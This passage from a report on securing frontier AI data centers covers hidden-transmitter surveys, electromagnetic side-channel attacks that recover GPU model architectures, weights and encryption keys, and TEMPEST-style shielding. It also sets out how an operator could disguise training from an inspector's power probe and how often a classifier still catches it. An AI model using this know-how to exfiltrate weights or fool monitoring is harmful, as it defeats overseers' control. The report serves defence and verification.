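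US rules now limit some of this equipment. In July 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced inverters with communication functions to its list of products that pose an unacceptable security risk. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters And Advanced Robotic Devices* notes that data centers use such inverters in their battery backup systems. New models generally can't enter the US market without special approval, but companies may keep using previously authorized models.

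In August, the FCC extended the listing to inverters with wired connections such as Ethernet. Mondaq's *FCC Issues Updates To Covered List Entry On Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* explains that the agency also narrowed the definition to inverters meant to operate in parallel with the public grid, so backup units that only supply a data center may not be covered. The listing includes any such inverter that can communicate remotely, whether or not the manufacturer disclosed the communication hardware, so it doesn't show that anyone found hidden radios.

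### Searching for transmitters

A radio survey can find transmitters that a company missed when it bought or inspected its equipment. A technician uses a spectrum analyzer, which shows the strength of radio signals at each frequency. The technician first records the signals that normally reach the building, such as those from phone masts and neighbors' Wi-Fi. They then walk through the rooms with an antenna, look for signals that don't match the record, and follow each one to where it is strongest.

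Continuous monitoring uses receivers fixed around the building to record signals and alert staff to new ones. The system can estimate where a transmitter is by comparing how strongly several receivers pick up its signal. Monitoring works best in a building without phones or Wi-Fi, where any signal that starts inside is suspicious, so the ban on personal devices also makes hidden transmitters easier to find.

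A survey can't detect a silent transmitter, and a hidden modem might stay off until a certain date or until it receives a command. Searchers can look for hidden electronics with a nonlinear junction detector, which sends out a radio signal and picks up the distorted echo that electronic components return. It can reveal a switched-off device inside a wall, but it is of little use next to a server rack, where nearly everything contains electronics. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests.

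Short transmissions are also easy to miss. Suppose a hidden device transmits for one second every hour, and a technician checks its frequency for 36 seconds in total. The chance of catching a transmission is about 1 percent. At one megabit per second, the device could send ten megabytes of research code in a little over three days, while a terabyte of weights would take about 900 years. Occasional surveys may therefore be enough to stop this device from leaking the weights, but not the code. A continuous monitor is much more likely to detect the device, provided it covers all the relevant frequencies at once. A cheaper receiver that scans one band after another may be tuned to the wrong band when the device transmits.

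A hidden device can also imitate a legitimate one. In a city office, a transmission that looks like a phone call or a neighbor's Wi-Fi may attract no attention, and the monitor has to determine whether it came from inside or outside the wall. Its estimate may be off by several meters, enough to mistake a transmitter in the Red Zone for a phone in the corridor. The company can reduce this problem by also keeping phones out of the surrounding rooms.

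An operator could also hide a link from inspectors who visit only occasionally by turning it off before they arrive. To detect it, the inspectors would need receivers that stay in place between visits, with seals to reveal tampering. But a sensitive receiver can also pick up stray signals from computers that have no radio, so the operator might reasonably worry that the inspectors would learn more than whether a hidden link exists.

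## What hardware emissions reveal about AI models

A computer gives off weak radio waves even with its radios removed. In 1985, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck publicly showed that an eavesdropper could use these waves to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from a distance, using an ordinary television set and some extra electronics. Governments already knew about the problem but kept most of their research secret.

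Screens of that era were easy to eavesdrop on because they drew the picture one dot at a time and redrew it dozens of times per second. The stray signal resembled a television broadcast, and a receiver had many chances to pick up the same picture. An AI chip does thousands of calculations at once, and its emissions can't simply be displayed, so an eavesdropper has to infer from them what the chip is doing.

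### Why chips leak

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many similar calculations in parallel. A GPU contains billions of transistors, tiny switches that draw a pulse of current when they change state. The power that this switching uses is roughly

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency.

Capacitance is the amount of charge the circuits store per volt, and the clock is a regular pulse that synchronizes the chip's parts. Activity, the share of the circuits that switch in each clock cycle, depends on the operation and the numbers being processed, so the current carries information about both.

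Every electric current creates a magnetic field. A GPU that uses 600 watts at 12 volts draws 50 amperes, which a cheap sensor beside the cable can detect. But the current returns through a neighboring wire in the opposite direction, and the two fields nearly cancel a short distance away, so a spy has to get very close to the cable to measure the current.

Faster signals travel farther. A wire radiates well when its length is a sizable fraction of the signal's wavelength, which is about 18 centimeters at 1.7 gigahertz, so even short tracks on a circuit board can act as antennas. Clocks are strong sources because they repeat at a nearly constant frequency. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, describe the signal from a GPU's clock as

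s(t) = A(t) × cos(2πft + φ),

where f is the clock frequency and φ is a constant shift in timing. The strength A(t) varies with the chip's work, much as the strength of an AM radio signal varies with the sound it carries. An eavesdropper can tune a receiver to f and record only A(t), which takes much cheaper equipment than recording the whole signal.

A computer's activity also affects the building's wiring. In *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis*, Wolf, Larson and Thornton (2026) plugged a sensor into an outlet near a server rack and on the same circuit. The sensor picked up a clear signal at 30 to 35 kilohertz while a program on one server was idle, and the signal disappeared when the program ran at full load.

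### How a recording becomes information

A trace is a recording of the signal over time. The easiest way to interpret one is to compare it with traces of known computations. An eavesdropper buys the same type of GPU as the target, runs many models on it, and trains a classifier to recognize the patterns in their traces. This works for features that affect the whole trace, such as the order of a model's layers.

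An eavesdropper needs correlation analysis to find a single secret number. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by an input that the eavesdropper knows, then stores the result. For every possible value of the weight, the eavesdropper calculates how many stored bits would change and checks which guess best matches the measured signal. If one guess predicts 2, 7 and 4 changed bits for three inputs, and the signal readings are 1.2, 1.7 and 1.4, the guess fits perfectly because the signal rises by 0.1 for each changed bit. A guess that predicts 6, 3 and 5 fits poorly because the signal is strongest where that guess predicts the fewest changes.

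Real traces are so noisy that extracting information about a model from them can take millions of recordings. The number needed grows roughly with the square of the loss in signal strength, so a signal ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as many.

### Four things a spy might want

A spy might want to learn whether a company is training a model, or to obtain the model's architecture, its weights or the keys that encrypt its data. The architecture is the arrangement of the model's layers, including their number, types and sizes. A yes or no is enough to reveal whether training is under way, a key is a few hundred bits long, and a basic description of an architecture fits on a page, but weights can take up terabytes.

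| Target | Hardware in the experiments | Position of the sensor | What researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether training is running | NVIDIA H200, a data center GPU | Clamped around the power cable | The type of work, with 97 percent accuracy |
| Architecture | Consumer GPUs | Up to 6 meters away, and through walls | Most layers and their settings |
| Weights | Small NVIDIA Jetson computers | Beside or directly above the chip | Up to 9,564 parameters, but no complete model |
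| Cryptographic keys | Encryption hardware | On the power supply | Complete keys |

### Recognizing a training run

The best evidence on a data center GPU comes from Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the wires that carry current to a single NVIDIA H200 NVL, leaving out the return wires so that the fields wouldn't cancel. They made 930 five-second recordings while the GPU ran 17 openly available language models (4 to 21 billion parameters) and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers.

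One classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have been right about 55 percent of the time.

Training is recognizable because each step has three phases. The model processes some text, then calculates how each weight contributed to its errors, then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the GPU briefly draws less current. Inference has only the first phase. Nearly all the signal's power was below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy was still about 95 percent when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256. A spy or an inspector could therefore use a fairly slow recorder.

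The inference recordings captured a simpler workload than much of what a real data center runs. The models only read text, whereas a chatbot also generates an answer one token at a time. Memory speed usually limits generation, as it does the weight update, so generation might be harder to distinguish from the weight update than reading is. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one card, while large training runs spread each step over thousands.

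### Recovering the architecture

A GPU usually finishes one step of a model's calculation before starting the next, and its power use drops briefly in between, which marks where each step ends. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used a $3 magnetic sensor a few millimeters from a GPU's power cable to record these changes and reconstruct complete network structures, including that of ResNet-101, an image-recognition network with about a hundred layers. The signal depended on the type of operation and the amount of data, but not on the values being computed, so this method can't recover weights.

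*CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) used radio waves to monitor a consumer GPU, the NVIDIA RTX 2080, from farther away. The researchers measured emissions at 1.7 gigahertz, where signal strength follows the chip's memory use. Manufacturers vary clock frequencies slightly to spread emissions over a wider band and reduce interference. The researchers learned the pattern of variation from their own GPU and reversed it, which let them make out individual layers of a model from two meters away, through an office wall.

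Xiao, Feng and colleagues extended the range to six meters in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026). They tested five consumer GPUs on 260 networks they hadn't used to train their classifier. With the antenna usually one meter from the computer, they matched 97.6 percent of the moments in the recordings to the right type of layer and estimated 94.0 percent of the layers' settings correctly. Recordings averaged about an eighth of a second, and the equipment fit into a backpack.

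At five meters, accuracy on one of the GPUs was still about 87 percent for layer types and 82 percent for settings. At seven meters, accuracy for layer types fell to 42 percent. Wood, glass and concrete walls made little difference, and a preliminary test with a dish antenna worked from more than ten meters. But when Xiao and colleagues trained the classifier on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, it got only about 70 percent of layer types right. A spy would do best to train the classifier on the same hardware the target uses, which a state could probably obtain.

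Some evidence also suggests that the power use of data center GPUs can reveal a model's architecture. *Energon* (2025) reports that an NVIDIA A40's power use differed visibly between language models with different numbers of layers and attention heads (components that relate words to one another). This doesn't show that someone outside the building could measure those differences.

Researchers have found similar leaks in the smaller chips that run AI inside devices such as cameras and drones. *CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU* examines emissions from a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, as it runs 15 popular image networks. The thesis *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware* presents an attack that identifies a network's layers one by one on a Xilinx accelerator. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), on protecting Google's small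 Edge TPU chips, cites TPUXtract, a 2025 framework by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues for extracting the settings of a network's layers.

A frontier developer would lose less from a stolen architecture than from stolen weights. The number and size of the layers may be useful to a competitor, but they don't include the training data or the values learned from it. But the description of an architecture is so short that a spy might get all of it in one visit.

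### Recovering weights

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two Jetson computers. They removed each chip's metal heatsink and placed a probe between electronic components next to the chip. They assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture and inputs, and they practiced on identical hardware. A layer adds up its results in stages, and each stage can depend on only one or a few weights, so they could guess the weights one at a time.

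Researchers extracted 9,564 parameters from the older Jetson Nano, all in the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image network with millions of parameters. This took up to 20 million emission traces, collected over ten days, and then about six minutes of computing for each 16-bit weight. From the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they extracted 316 parameters in one layer. They said extracting the full model was beyond their computing resources but not beyond those of a wealthy company or a state.

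In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked the tensor cores of a Jetson Orin Nano. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply blocks of numbers, and modern language models rely heavily on them. The cores combine each weight with several inputs at once. Earlier methods treated most of this parallel work as noise, but *Kraken* adds up the predicted signals from all the calculations that use the same weight. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network, typically with a few hundred thousand traces or fewer per weight instead of millions. For one weight, combining three points in each trace revealed the right value after about 10,000 traces.

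The researchers needed some control over the network's inputs, because they set most of them to zero so that each result depended on only one weight. Someone who sends text to a language model can't do this directly, because the model first converts every token into a fixed list of numbers.

The same team also tried to recover weights from a distance. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, and placed an antenna one meter away behind glass. They assumed the attacker already knew seven weights in a group of eight, which left 5,106 possible values for the last one. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first in one part of the model, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. The signal contains some information about weights, but Horvath and colleagues say exploiting it isn't yet practical.

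A spy may not need to extract all of a model's weights. Some companies fine-tune a model whose weights are public using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of additional weights. The spy could download the public model and would need to extract only the additional weights. Frontier developers train their own models from scratch, so this is mainly a risk for companies that adapt other people's models.

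### Recovering encryption keys

Encryption keys are a much older target than AI models. Paul Kocher and colleagues showed in 1999 that they could extract keys for DES, an encryption standard, by measuring the power consumption of the hardware that used them, according to Wolf and colleagues.

AES, the standard that replaced DES, shows why keys are vulnerable. A 128-bit AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But early in the calculation, AES combines each of the key's 16 bytes with a single byte of data. An eavesdropper can therefore test the key against the traces one byte at a time, with 256 possible values for each byte and only 4,096 guesses in total. *Kraken* notes that researchers have also attacked AES from a distance using radio emissions.

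Stealing an encryption key may be the most realistic way to use emissions to get a model's weights. A spy who stole one of the encrypted disks that couriers carry between Weight Enclaves and extracted its key from emissions could read everything on it without measuring any weights.

Network encryptors are also exposed, because a spy who taps the outgoing fiber can compare the encrypted data with the encryptor's emissions. The company can make this harder by changing keys often, which gives the spy fewer traces of each key, and by choosing encryptors that their makers have tested against side-channel attacks.

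### From one chip to a hall of thousands

Most of these experiments involved one chip and a sensor close to it, so they do not show that an antenna across the street could read a frontier model's weights.

In open air, a signal is about 24 dB weaker at 100 meters than at 6 meters, and a data center's walls and metal racks would weaken it further. A state could recover some of this loss with a large antenna and a sensitive receiver.

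Overlapping signals are a bigger problem for the spy. If an antenna picks up 10,000 similar GPUs equally well while they work on unrelated tasks, each GPU contributes only a ten-thousandth of the signal's power. An attack that took 100,000 traces with a single chip would then take about a billion. The spy could try to separate the chips' signals by using several antennas. Xiao and colleagues suggest this for models that run on more than one GPU, but they left it to future work.

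The number of weights is another obstacle. A terabyte holds 500 billion 16-bit weights. At six minutes per weight, the rate in *BarraCUDA*, the computation needed to recover them all would take about 5.7 million years on one GPU, or 57 years on 100,000. Better methods could shorten this a great deal. But the spy would still need usable measurements from every chip that held part of the model, and would have to know the model's inputs, which are hard for an outsider to learn when the model runs in an air-gapped enclave.

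A spy could instead hide sensors in servers before delivery, which would solve the problem of distance. But the recordings are enormous. *BarraCUDA* used up to 20 million traces of 400,000 samples each, or 8 terabytes at one byte per sample, to recover fewer than 10,000 parameters. A hidden device would have to analyze its recordings on the spot, and the spy would still need a way to get the results out.

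Overlapping signals from many chips hide some activity better than others. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs usually finish a step and update their weights at about the same time. When 10,000 equal signals rise and fall together, their total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, compared with about 100 times if they vary independently. A whole data center's power line might therefore reveal training more clearly than a single chip's emissions would. Batteries and power equipment could smooth out the pattern, and Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment used only one card, so it can't show how much of the pattern would remain.

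The architecture falls in between. If many chips run the same layers in step, their signals could reinforce each other, but small timing differences would blur the signals from layers that run only briefly. The experiments at six meters are a good reason to keep strangers out of the rooms next to a GPU, but they're weak evidence that anyone could infer a frontier model's architecture from outside a guarded site.

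### What an inspector could measure

An inspector who is allowed to put a probe on each power cable doesn't have to deal with distance or overlapping signals. The probe's readings are also harder to fake than the power readings that GPUs report about themselves. The operator's software collects the GPUs' readings, so it could invent them or replay readings from permitted work. To fool an outside probe, the operator would have to change the work itself.

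Gargiulo and Kulp tested this by disguising training as inference in four ways and making 680 more recordings. They split each weight update into small pieces, slowed training, mixed training steps with decoy inference, or hid LoRA updates in a long stretch of inference. For the four models whose training speeds they report, the disguises cut speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

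The table shows the share of disguised training that the classifier caught, with 95 percent intervals. In the right-hand column, the classifier's training data included the other three disguises but not the one being tested.

| Disguise | Classifier trained on honest recordings only | Classifier also trained on the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the weight update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing down | 74–92% | 100% |
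| Mixing in decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Hiding LoRA updates in inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra check for power dips | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Hidden LoRA updates were difficult to catch because they took up only about 1 percent of each recording. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a check that looks for a single short dip in the current. It measures

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ typical level).

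If the signal normally measures 100 and falls to 32 during an update, the dip's depth is 0.68, which is about the median for hidden LoRA updates. The thresholds ranged from 0.32 to 0.47, depending on how the classifier was trained. The check also requires most of the signal's power during the dip to be at low frequencies, which helps distinguish a GPU that is updating weights from an idle one.

These results are promising, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the check after learning which disguise had caused trouble. An operator who knew about the check could try to fill the dip with other work. They also chose the thresholds so that the check added no false alarms on their honest recordings, so the rate in a real data center could be higher. If an inspector checked 10,000 GPUs once a day and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent, there would be about 100 false alarms daily. The inspector could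 repeat the recordings before accusing anyone, but this would help less if the same harmless program caused the same error each time.

An operator also has reason to worry about what else the probe records. Maia and colleagues recovered architectures from the magnetic field of a power cable, the same kind of signal that the inspector would measure. Lowering the sampling rate might not solve this. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked at about 38,000 samples per second, but Xiao and colleagues recovered architectures from radio recordings they had reduced to 10,000 samples per second.

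It would be safer to use a sealed device that analyzes the signal on site, deletes the recording and reports only the type of work. Both sides would have to examine the device first, as with any instrument an inspector brings in.

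## Shielding and filtering against emissions

Researchers have recovered model architectures from GPUs six meters away, even through walls. A company can defend itself by buying equipment that emits less, putting metal around the equipment, or controlling enough of the surrounding space that nobody can bring a receiver close.

A researcher at a Bell laboratory discovered the problem of emissions by accident during the Second World War while testing a device that encrypted teletypewriter messages, according to a declassified history from the Department of Defense. Under NSA's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), a government specialist looks for the most cost-effective combination of remedies for each site.

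The US government doesn't use countermeasures against emissions at every site. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), a congressional audit report, called them very costly and asked for better evaluations of where the military needed them. Under a current military checklist, STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), officials consider them for all sites outside the continental United States but only for selected sites within it. Thiergart and colleagues require them in every Red Zone.

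### Quieter equipment

Manufacturers can reduce a computer's electromagnetic emissions with a metal case, shielded cables and filters. NSA's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), usually called TEMPEST/1-92, describes the US test for such equipment. Testers measure radiation one meter from the machine and compare it with one of three sets of limits, of which Level I is the strictest. Equipment that meets only Level II or III needs a protected environment around it.

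NSA blacked out about half of the document's 172 pages, including the emission limits, before releasing it, so a company can't look up how weak a server's emissions must be. Certified equipment would also probably be a poor fit for an AI cluster, because manufacturers would have to redesign and retest each new generation of servers.

Thiergart and colleagues seem to be mistaken in citing TEMPEST/1-92 as the basis for building Red Zones. The document covers individual pieces of equipment in a laboratory, and NSA states that it "does not apply to facilities". NSA's guidance on installation and enclosures would be a better basis.

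### Distance

The inspectable space is the area around the equipment where spying isn't practical, or where the owner has legal authority to find and remove a spy's device. It extends in three dimensions, so the nearest uncontrolled point may be a neighbor's office upstairs.

In open air, a radio signal is 26 dB weaker at 20 meters than at 1 meter, and 40 dB weaker at 100 meters. The NSA uses 20 and 100 meters as the boundaries between its three facility zones. Sites that have less than 8 meters of separation, or that share a wall with strangers, may need additional precautions. Beyond 100 meters, several of the installation rules no longer apply.

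Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided which zone class Red Zones should have. A single class would make little sense. A data center on its own campus may have 100 meters of guarded land on every side, while a research office in San Francisco may share walls and floors with other tenants. The office would need equipment that emits less or better shielding.

### Separating the cables

A telephone line or other metal wire can pick up signals from a nearby cable that carries protected data and take them out of the building. To prevent this, NSA separates "red" equipment and lines, which carry unencrypted protected information, from "black" ones, which carry only encrypted or unprotected information. The draft SL5 standard uses the same colors for its zones.

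Red computers that meet Level I should be at least 50 centimeters from black lines that leave the inspectable space, and other red computers should be at least a meter away. Red and black wires should be 5 centimeters apart, or 15 centimeters if they run side by side for more than 30 meters. Red and black fibers can share a cable tray but not a single multifiber cable, because somebody might connect the wrong fiber. The NSA treats a red fiber cable with a steel strengthening wire as a metal line.

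Water pipes and air ducts can also carry signals out. The usual remedy is a nonconductive section at the edge of the inspectable space. Building codes sometimes prevent this, for example by restricting the materials in a sprinkler system.

### Building a Red Zone

Thiergart and colleagues base the construction of Red Zones on ICD 705, the US directive for rooms in which staff handle especially sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier and block enough sound to prevent eavesdropping. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, and then they must stay shut and block radio signals and light.

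The room also needs motion detectors and sensors at every entrance. Guards have to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. A hall of running servers presumably counts as material in the open. The company's own vetting replaces government clearances, and its security chief accredits the room. For the detailed rules, Thiergart and colleagues cite the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), which the center revised in 2021.

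These rooms are not strong radio shields. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, they often rely partly on the distance to the edge of the site. A typical wall contains metal foil between two layers of drywall, and builders pierce the foil when they screw on the outer layer.

In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* compares measurements from an ICD 705 facility and one built to a stricter NSA specification. The stricter facility blocked at least 55 dB more on average, and up to 80 dB more at some points. The article attributes part of the gap to the ICD 705 facility's windows and to the usual foil, which blocks less above about 1.5 gigahertz. However, the ICD 705 facility also had shielded doors and power filters, which such rooms often lack. The measurements were taken before the outer drywall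 went up, and its screws would probably have weakened the shielding further. The comparison is also limited by its sample of only two facilities.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore add shielded racks for the Weight Enclave systems that process designated models. These racks must meet the stricter specification, the *National Security Agency Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106. It covers frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz and requires at least 100 dB of isolation on power lines across that range.

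A private company can build and test such an enclosure from public documents, because NSA released the text of the specification in 2000. But those documents aren't enough to determine how much shielding a particular server needs. The emission limits are secret, and the main instructions on protecting facilities were also secret in 1995. Government agencies get this judgment from a certified TEMPEST authority, who has to be a government employee.

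### What 100 dB means

A 100 dB shield lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. If an attack works from six meters in the open, the same equipment would have to be within 0.06 millimeters of the source to receive as strong a signal through the shield. With 50 dB of shielding, it would have to be within about 2 centimeters.

A state would have better equipment than the researchers did. If its receiver were 50 dB more sensitive, a 50 dB shield would only reduce the attack's range to the original six meters, while a 100 dB shield would still limit it to 2 centimeters. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether shielded racks need to meet NSA 94-106 in full or a reduced version. This calculation favors the full version for racks near uncontrolled space, but a rack in the middle of a large guarded campus may need less.

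### Why gaps matter more than thickness

A radio wave entering metal gets weaker by about 8.7 dB for every skin depth it travels. The skin depth is

δ = √(ρ ÷ (πfμ)),

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency and μ is its magnetic permeability. MIRI gives a value of about 7 micrometers for mild steel at 800 megahertz. A sheet 1 millimeter thick is therefore about 140 skin depths thick and should absorb some 1,200 dB. No receiver could detect what came through the metal itself, so thicker steel wouldn't help at this frequency.

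Radio gets out through seams, doors, vents and cables instead. As a rule of thumb, a narrow gap of length L limits shielding to

20 × log₁₀(wavelength ÷ 2L) dB.

At 1 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 30 centimeters, a gap 1.5 centimeters long limits the enclosure to about 20 dB of shielding, however thick the steel. Reaching 100 dB requires the metal to be in contact almost everywhere, so builders weld the seams or bolt them tightly together. In foil-lined rooms, they bond the seams and seal the edges with conductive material, according to DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025).

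Doors are harder to shield because they have to open. DAVIS Construction describes doors with compression gaskets and knife-edge seals that keep metal in contact around the frame. In Compliance Magazine reports that no door on the market meets both the usual sound requirements for a secure room and the radio requirements of NSA 94-106. Fitting a high-security lock into a 100 dB door usually means modifying the lock, which voids its security rating. The solution is to install two doors, one that blocks sound and carries the lock, and another that blocks radio signals. The vestibule at each Red Zone entrance may have room for both.

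Metal lets more radiation through at low frequencies, where the skin depth is greater. The table compares an older NSA requirement, 73-2A, with the performance of a commercial steel enclosure. The requirement is from Interference Technology's *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015), and the enclosure's performance is from ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 RF Shielded Enclosures* (2012).

| Type of signal | NSA 73-2A, often met with foil | Commercial steel enclosure |
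|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field, 1 kHz | 10 dB | 20 dB |
| Magnetic field, 10 kHz | 20 dB | 56 dB |
| Radio wave, 1 GHz | 50 dB | 100 dB |
| Radio wave, 10 GHz | No requirement | 100 dB |

The weak protection at 1 kilohertz matters because the current a GPU draws during training varies mostly at low frequencies. Distance helps, since the magnetic field of a small current loop falls with the cube of the distance. Moving ten times farther away weakens the field by 60 dB, compared with 20 dB for an ordinary radio wave.

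### Vents and tubes

Air and fiber can pass through a shield in narrow metal tubes. A tube carries radio waves only above its cutoff frequency, because longer waves don't fit across it. For a round tube filled with air,

cutoff in gigahertz ≈ 176 ÷ diameter in millimeters.

Below the cutoff, the signal weakens along the tube by about

32 × (length ÷ diameter) × √(1 − (frequency ÷ cutoff)²) dB.

For example, a tube 10 millimeters wide and 50 millimeters long has a cutoff frequency of 17.6 gigahertz. At 10 gigahertz it weakens a signal by 32 × 5 × 0.82, or about 130 dB. A honeycomb vent consists of many small tubes side by side, so air gets through easily. Radio waves can leak a little through every tube, so a large panel blocks less than a single tube of the same shape.

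An optical fiber can run through a tube because light has a far higher frequency than the cutoff. NSA describes devices that carry a signal through a shield this way with more than 120 dB of isolation up to 10 gigahertz. In Compliance Magazine recommends the method as a cheap alternative to filtering copper data cables. The fiber's glass and plastic lower the cutoff somewhat, so the designer has to leave a margin. A metal wire in the cable would ruin the shielding, because the wire and tube would act like a coaxial cable and carry low frequencies too.

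NSA 94-106 dates from 1994 and requires tests only up to 10 gigahertz. The fastest electrical links in current AI servers use higher frequencies. Solid steel blocks these frequencies well, but a vent or tube sized for 10 gigahertz may not. A company should therefore choose narrower vents and tubes and test them at the frequencies its servers use.

### Power filters

Servers need metal power cables, and without a filter these would carry signals through the shield. A low-pass filter lets slow changes in current through and blocks fast ones. Its coils resist fast changes, and its capacitors divert them into the wall of the enclosure.

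The filter has to pass the 50 or 60 hertz of the electricity supply. According to MIRI, in practice it also has to pass frequencies at least ten times higher to avoid wasting power, and many commercial TEMPEST filters pass signals in the kilohertz range. Such filters fall short of NSA 94-106, which requires 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kilohertz upward. UFGS, a US military guide specification, sets requirements for shielded enclosures only from 14 kilohertz. A buyer therefore has to check the lowest frequency that a filter blocks.

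Even a perfect filter couldn't hide a large training run, because the dips in power between training steps are much slower than the supply's 60 cycles per second. A battery can smooth them by charging during the dips and supplying extra power in between. NSA notes that a solid-state backup supply, which converts the incoming current to direct current and back, should in theory isolate the line well. But it will hide slow changes only if its battery smooths them.

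NSA's 1995 guidance waives filtering for a building whose transformer is inside the inspectable space and has an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes. A single modern AI rack can draw that much. The waiver probably assumes that many machines on a large supply will mask one another's signals. But the power draw of GPUs in a training run tends to rise and fall together, so a company that wants to hide its training shouldn't rely on the waiver.

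NSA prefers to filter each piece of equipment separately rather than the whole building at once, partly because large currents can saturate a filter's coils and make it less effective. MIRI counts 64 power connections for a group of eight NVIDIA racks and expects filters to be among the largest costs of shielding them.

### Shielding an AI rack

Ordinary shielded rooms hold people and desktop equipment. MIRI points out that an enclosure for AI racks would need to let in much more air and power, plus many optical links, which makes 100 dB of attenuation difficult to reach.

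Liquid cooling makes shielding easier because it reduces the open vent area a rack needs. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and liquid cooling removes 100 of them. If air removes the other 20 and warms by 15°C, the rack needs about 1.1 cubic meters of air per second. At two meters per second, that flow requires more than half a square meter of open vent for intake and the same for exhaust. Cooling the entire rack with air would require six times the vent area, which is more than the area of the rack's front.

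Water in a metal coolant pipe lets lower-frequency signals through. It slows radio waves about ninefold, which lowers the pipe's cutoff frequency by the same factor. An empty pipe 50 millimeters wide blocks frequencies below about 3.5 gigahertz, while the same pipe full of water blocks only those below about 0.4 gigahertz. Water also absorbs radio waves, especially at higher frequencies, so a long metal pipe would still weaken them. A plastic section in the pipe doesn't fully stop signals, because the coolant conducts some electricity. MIRI recommends grounding both the pipe and the water to the enclosure.

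MIRI proposes a cheaper enclosure, made of thin sheet metal and holding eight racks. Cables, pipes and air would enter through conduits with at least two right-angle bends, with honeycomb mesh over the openings. Radio noise would mask much of the remaining leakage. MIRI designed this for inspectors who want to stop an operator from running hidden AI work and can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second. That rate would be too high for a company protecting secrets, because its research code could leak within hours.

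Opening a rack for repairs also interrupts its shielding. If a site has 1,000 shielded racks and technicians open each one every three months, they open about 11 racks a day. The room's shielding then has to contain the emissions of any rack running with its door open.

Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Shielding each rack puts the barrier close to the source and protects against a receiver hidden elsewhere in the hall. Shielding a whole room requires fewer doors and lets staff replace a server without opening the shield, but a receiver inside the room can pick up emissions from every rack. The draft uses both, which seems reasonable for the most sensitive models.

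They also leave open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that serve several Red Zones. A shared pipe or power line could carry signals from one zone to another, or to a plant room that outside contractors enter. Separate systems would be safer but would need more equipment and space.

### Testing and wear

NSA requires a test of the finished enclosure. Where possible, testers put a transmitter inside and a receiver outside, then measure how much the wall weakens the signal. For magnetic and electric fields, the two antennas are 61 centimeters apart plus the thickness of the wall. The testers check the entire door frame, the ducts, the filters and every accessible joint, as well as at least one point for every 17 square meters of surface. The lowest reading becomes the rating for the whole enclosure, so if the walls reach 110 dB but one hinge reaches only 60 dB, the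 enclosure is rated at 60 dB.

Testing the shielding takes a lot of work at the scale of a data center. A hall measuring 100 by 50 meters and 10 meters high has about 13,000 square meters of surface, which would require nearly 780 test positions. NSA's list comes to 13 measurements per position, or about 10,000 in all, not counting the doors and vents. Testing 1,000 separately shielded racks, at the minimum of four positions each, would take 52,000 measurements. UFGS also recommends moving the antenna continuously along the seams, since a test at fixed points can miss a small gap.

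Filters have to run at full load for ten hours before their test. Their cases may warm by no more than 25°C, and they may reduce the voltage by no more than 2 percent. On a 120-kilowatt rack, a 2 percent loss could turn 2.4 kilowatts into heat inside the filters.

Enclosures get worse with use. Doors sag and wear down their gaskets, heavy equipment bends the floor, bolts loosen, and different metals corrode where they touch. NSA expects an enclosure to keep its rating for at least five years with routine maintenance, but contractors can ruin the shielding much sooner by making holes in it. *In Compliance Magazine* describes ceilings with hundreds or thousands of holes for the rods that hold up pipes, ducts and cables. A test before this work would miss the damage, so the company should test again once the servers are running. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011),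 a US Navy guide specification, lists a final in-service test for welded enclosures.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance a company's own certification provides compared with government accreditation. An outside laboratory could measure the shielding reliably, but deciding whether the remaining emissions reveal anything is harder because it requires either the secret limits or a company's own side-channel experiments on its servers.

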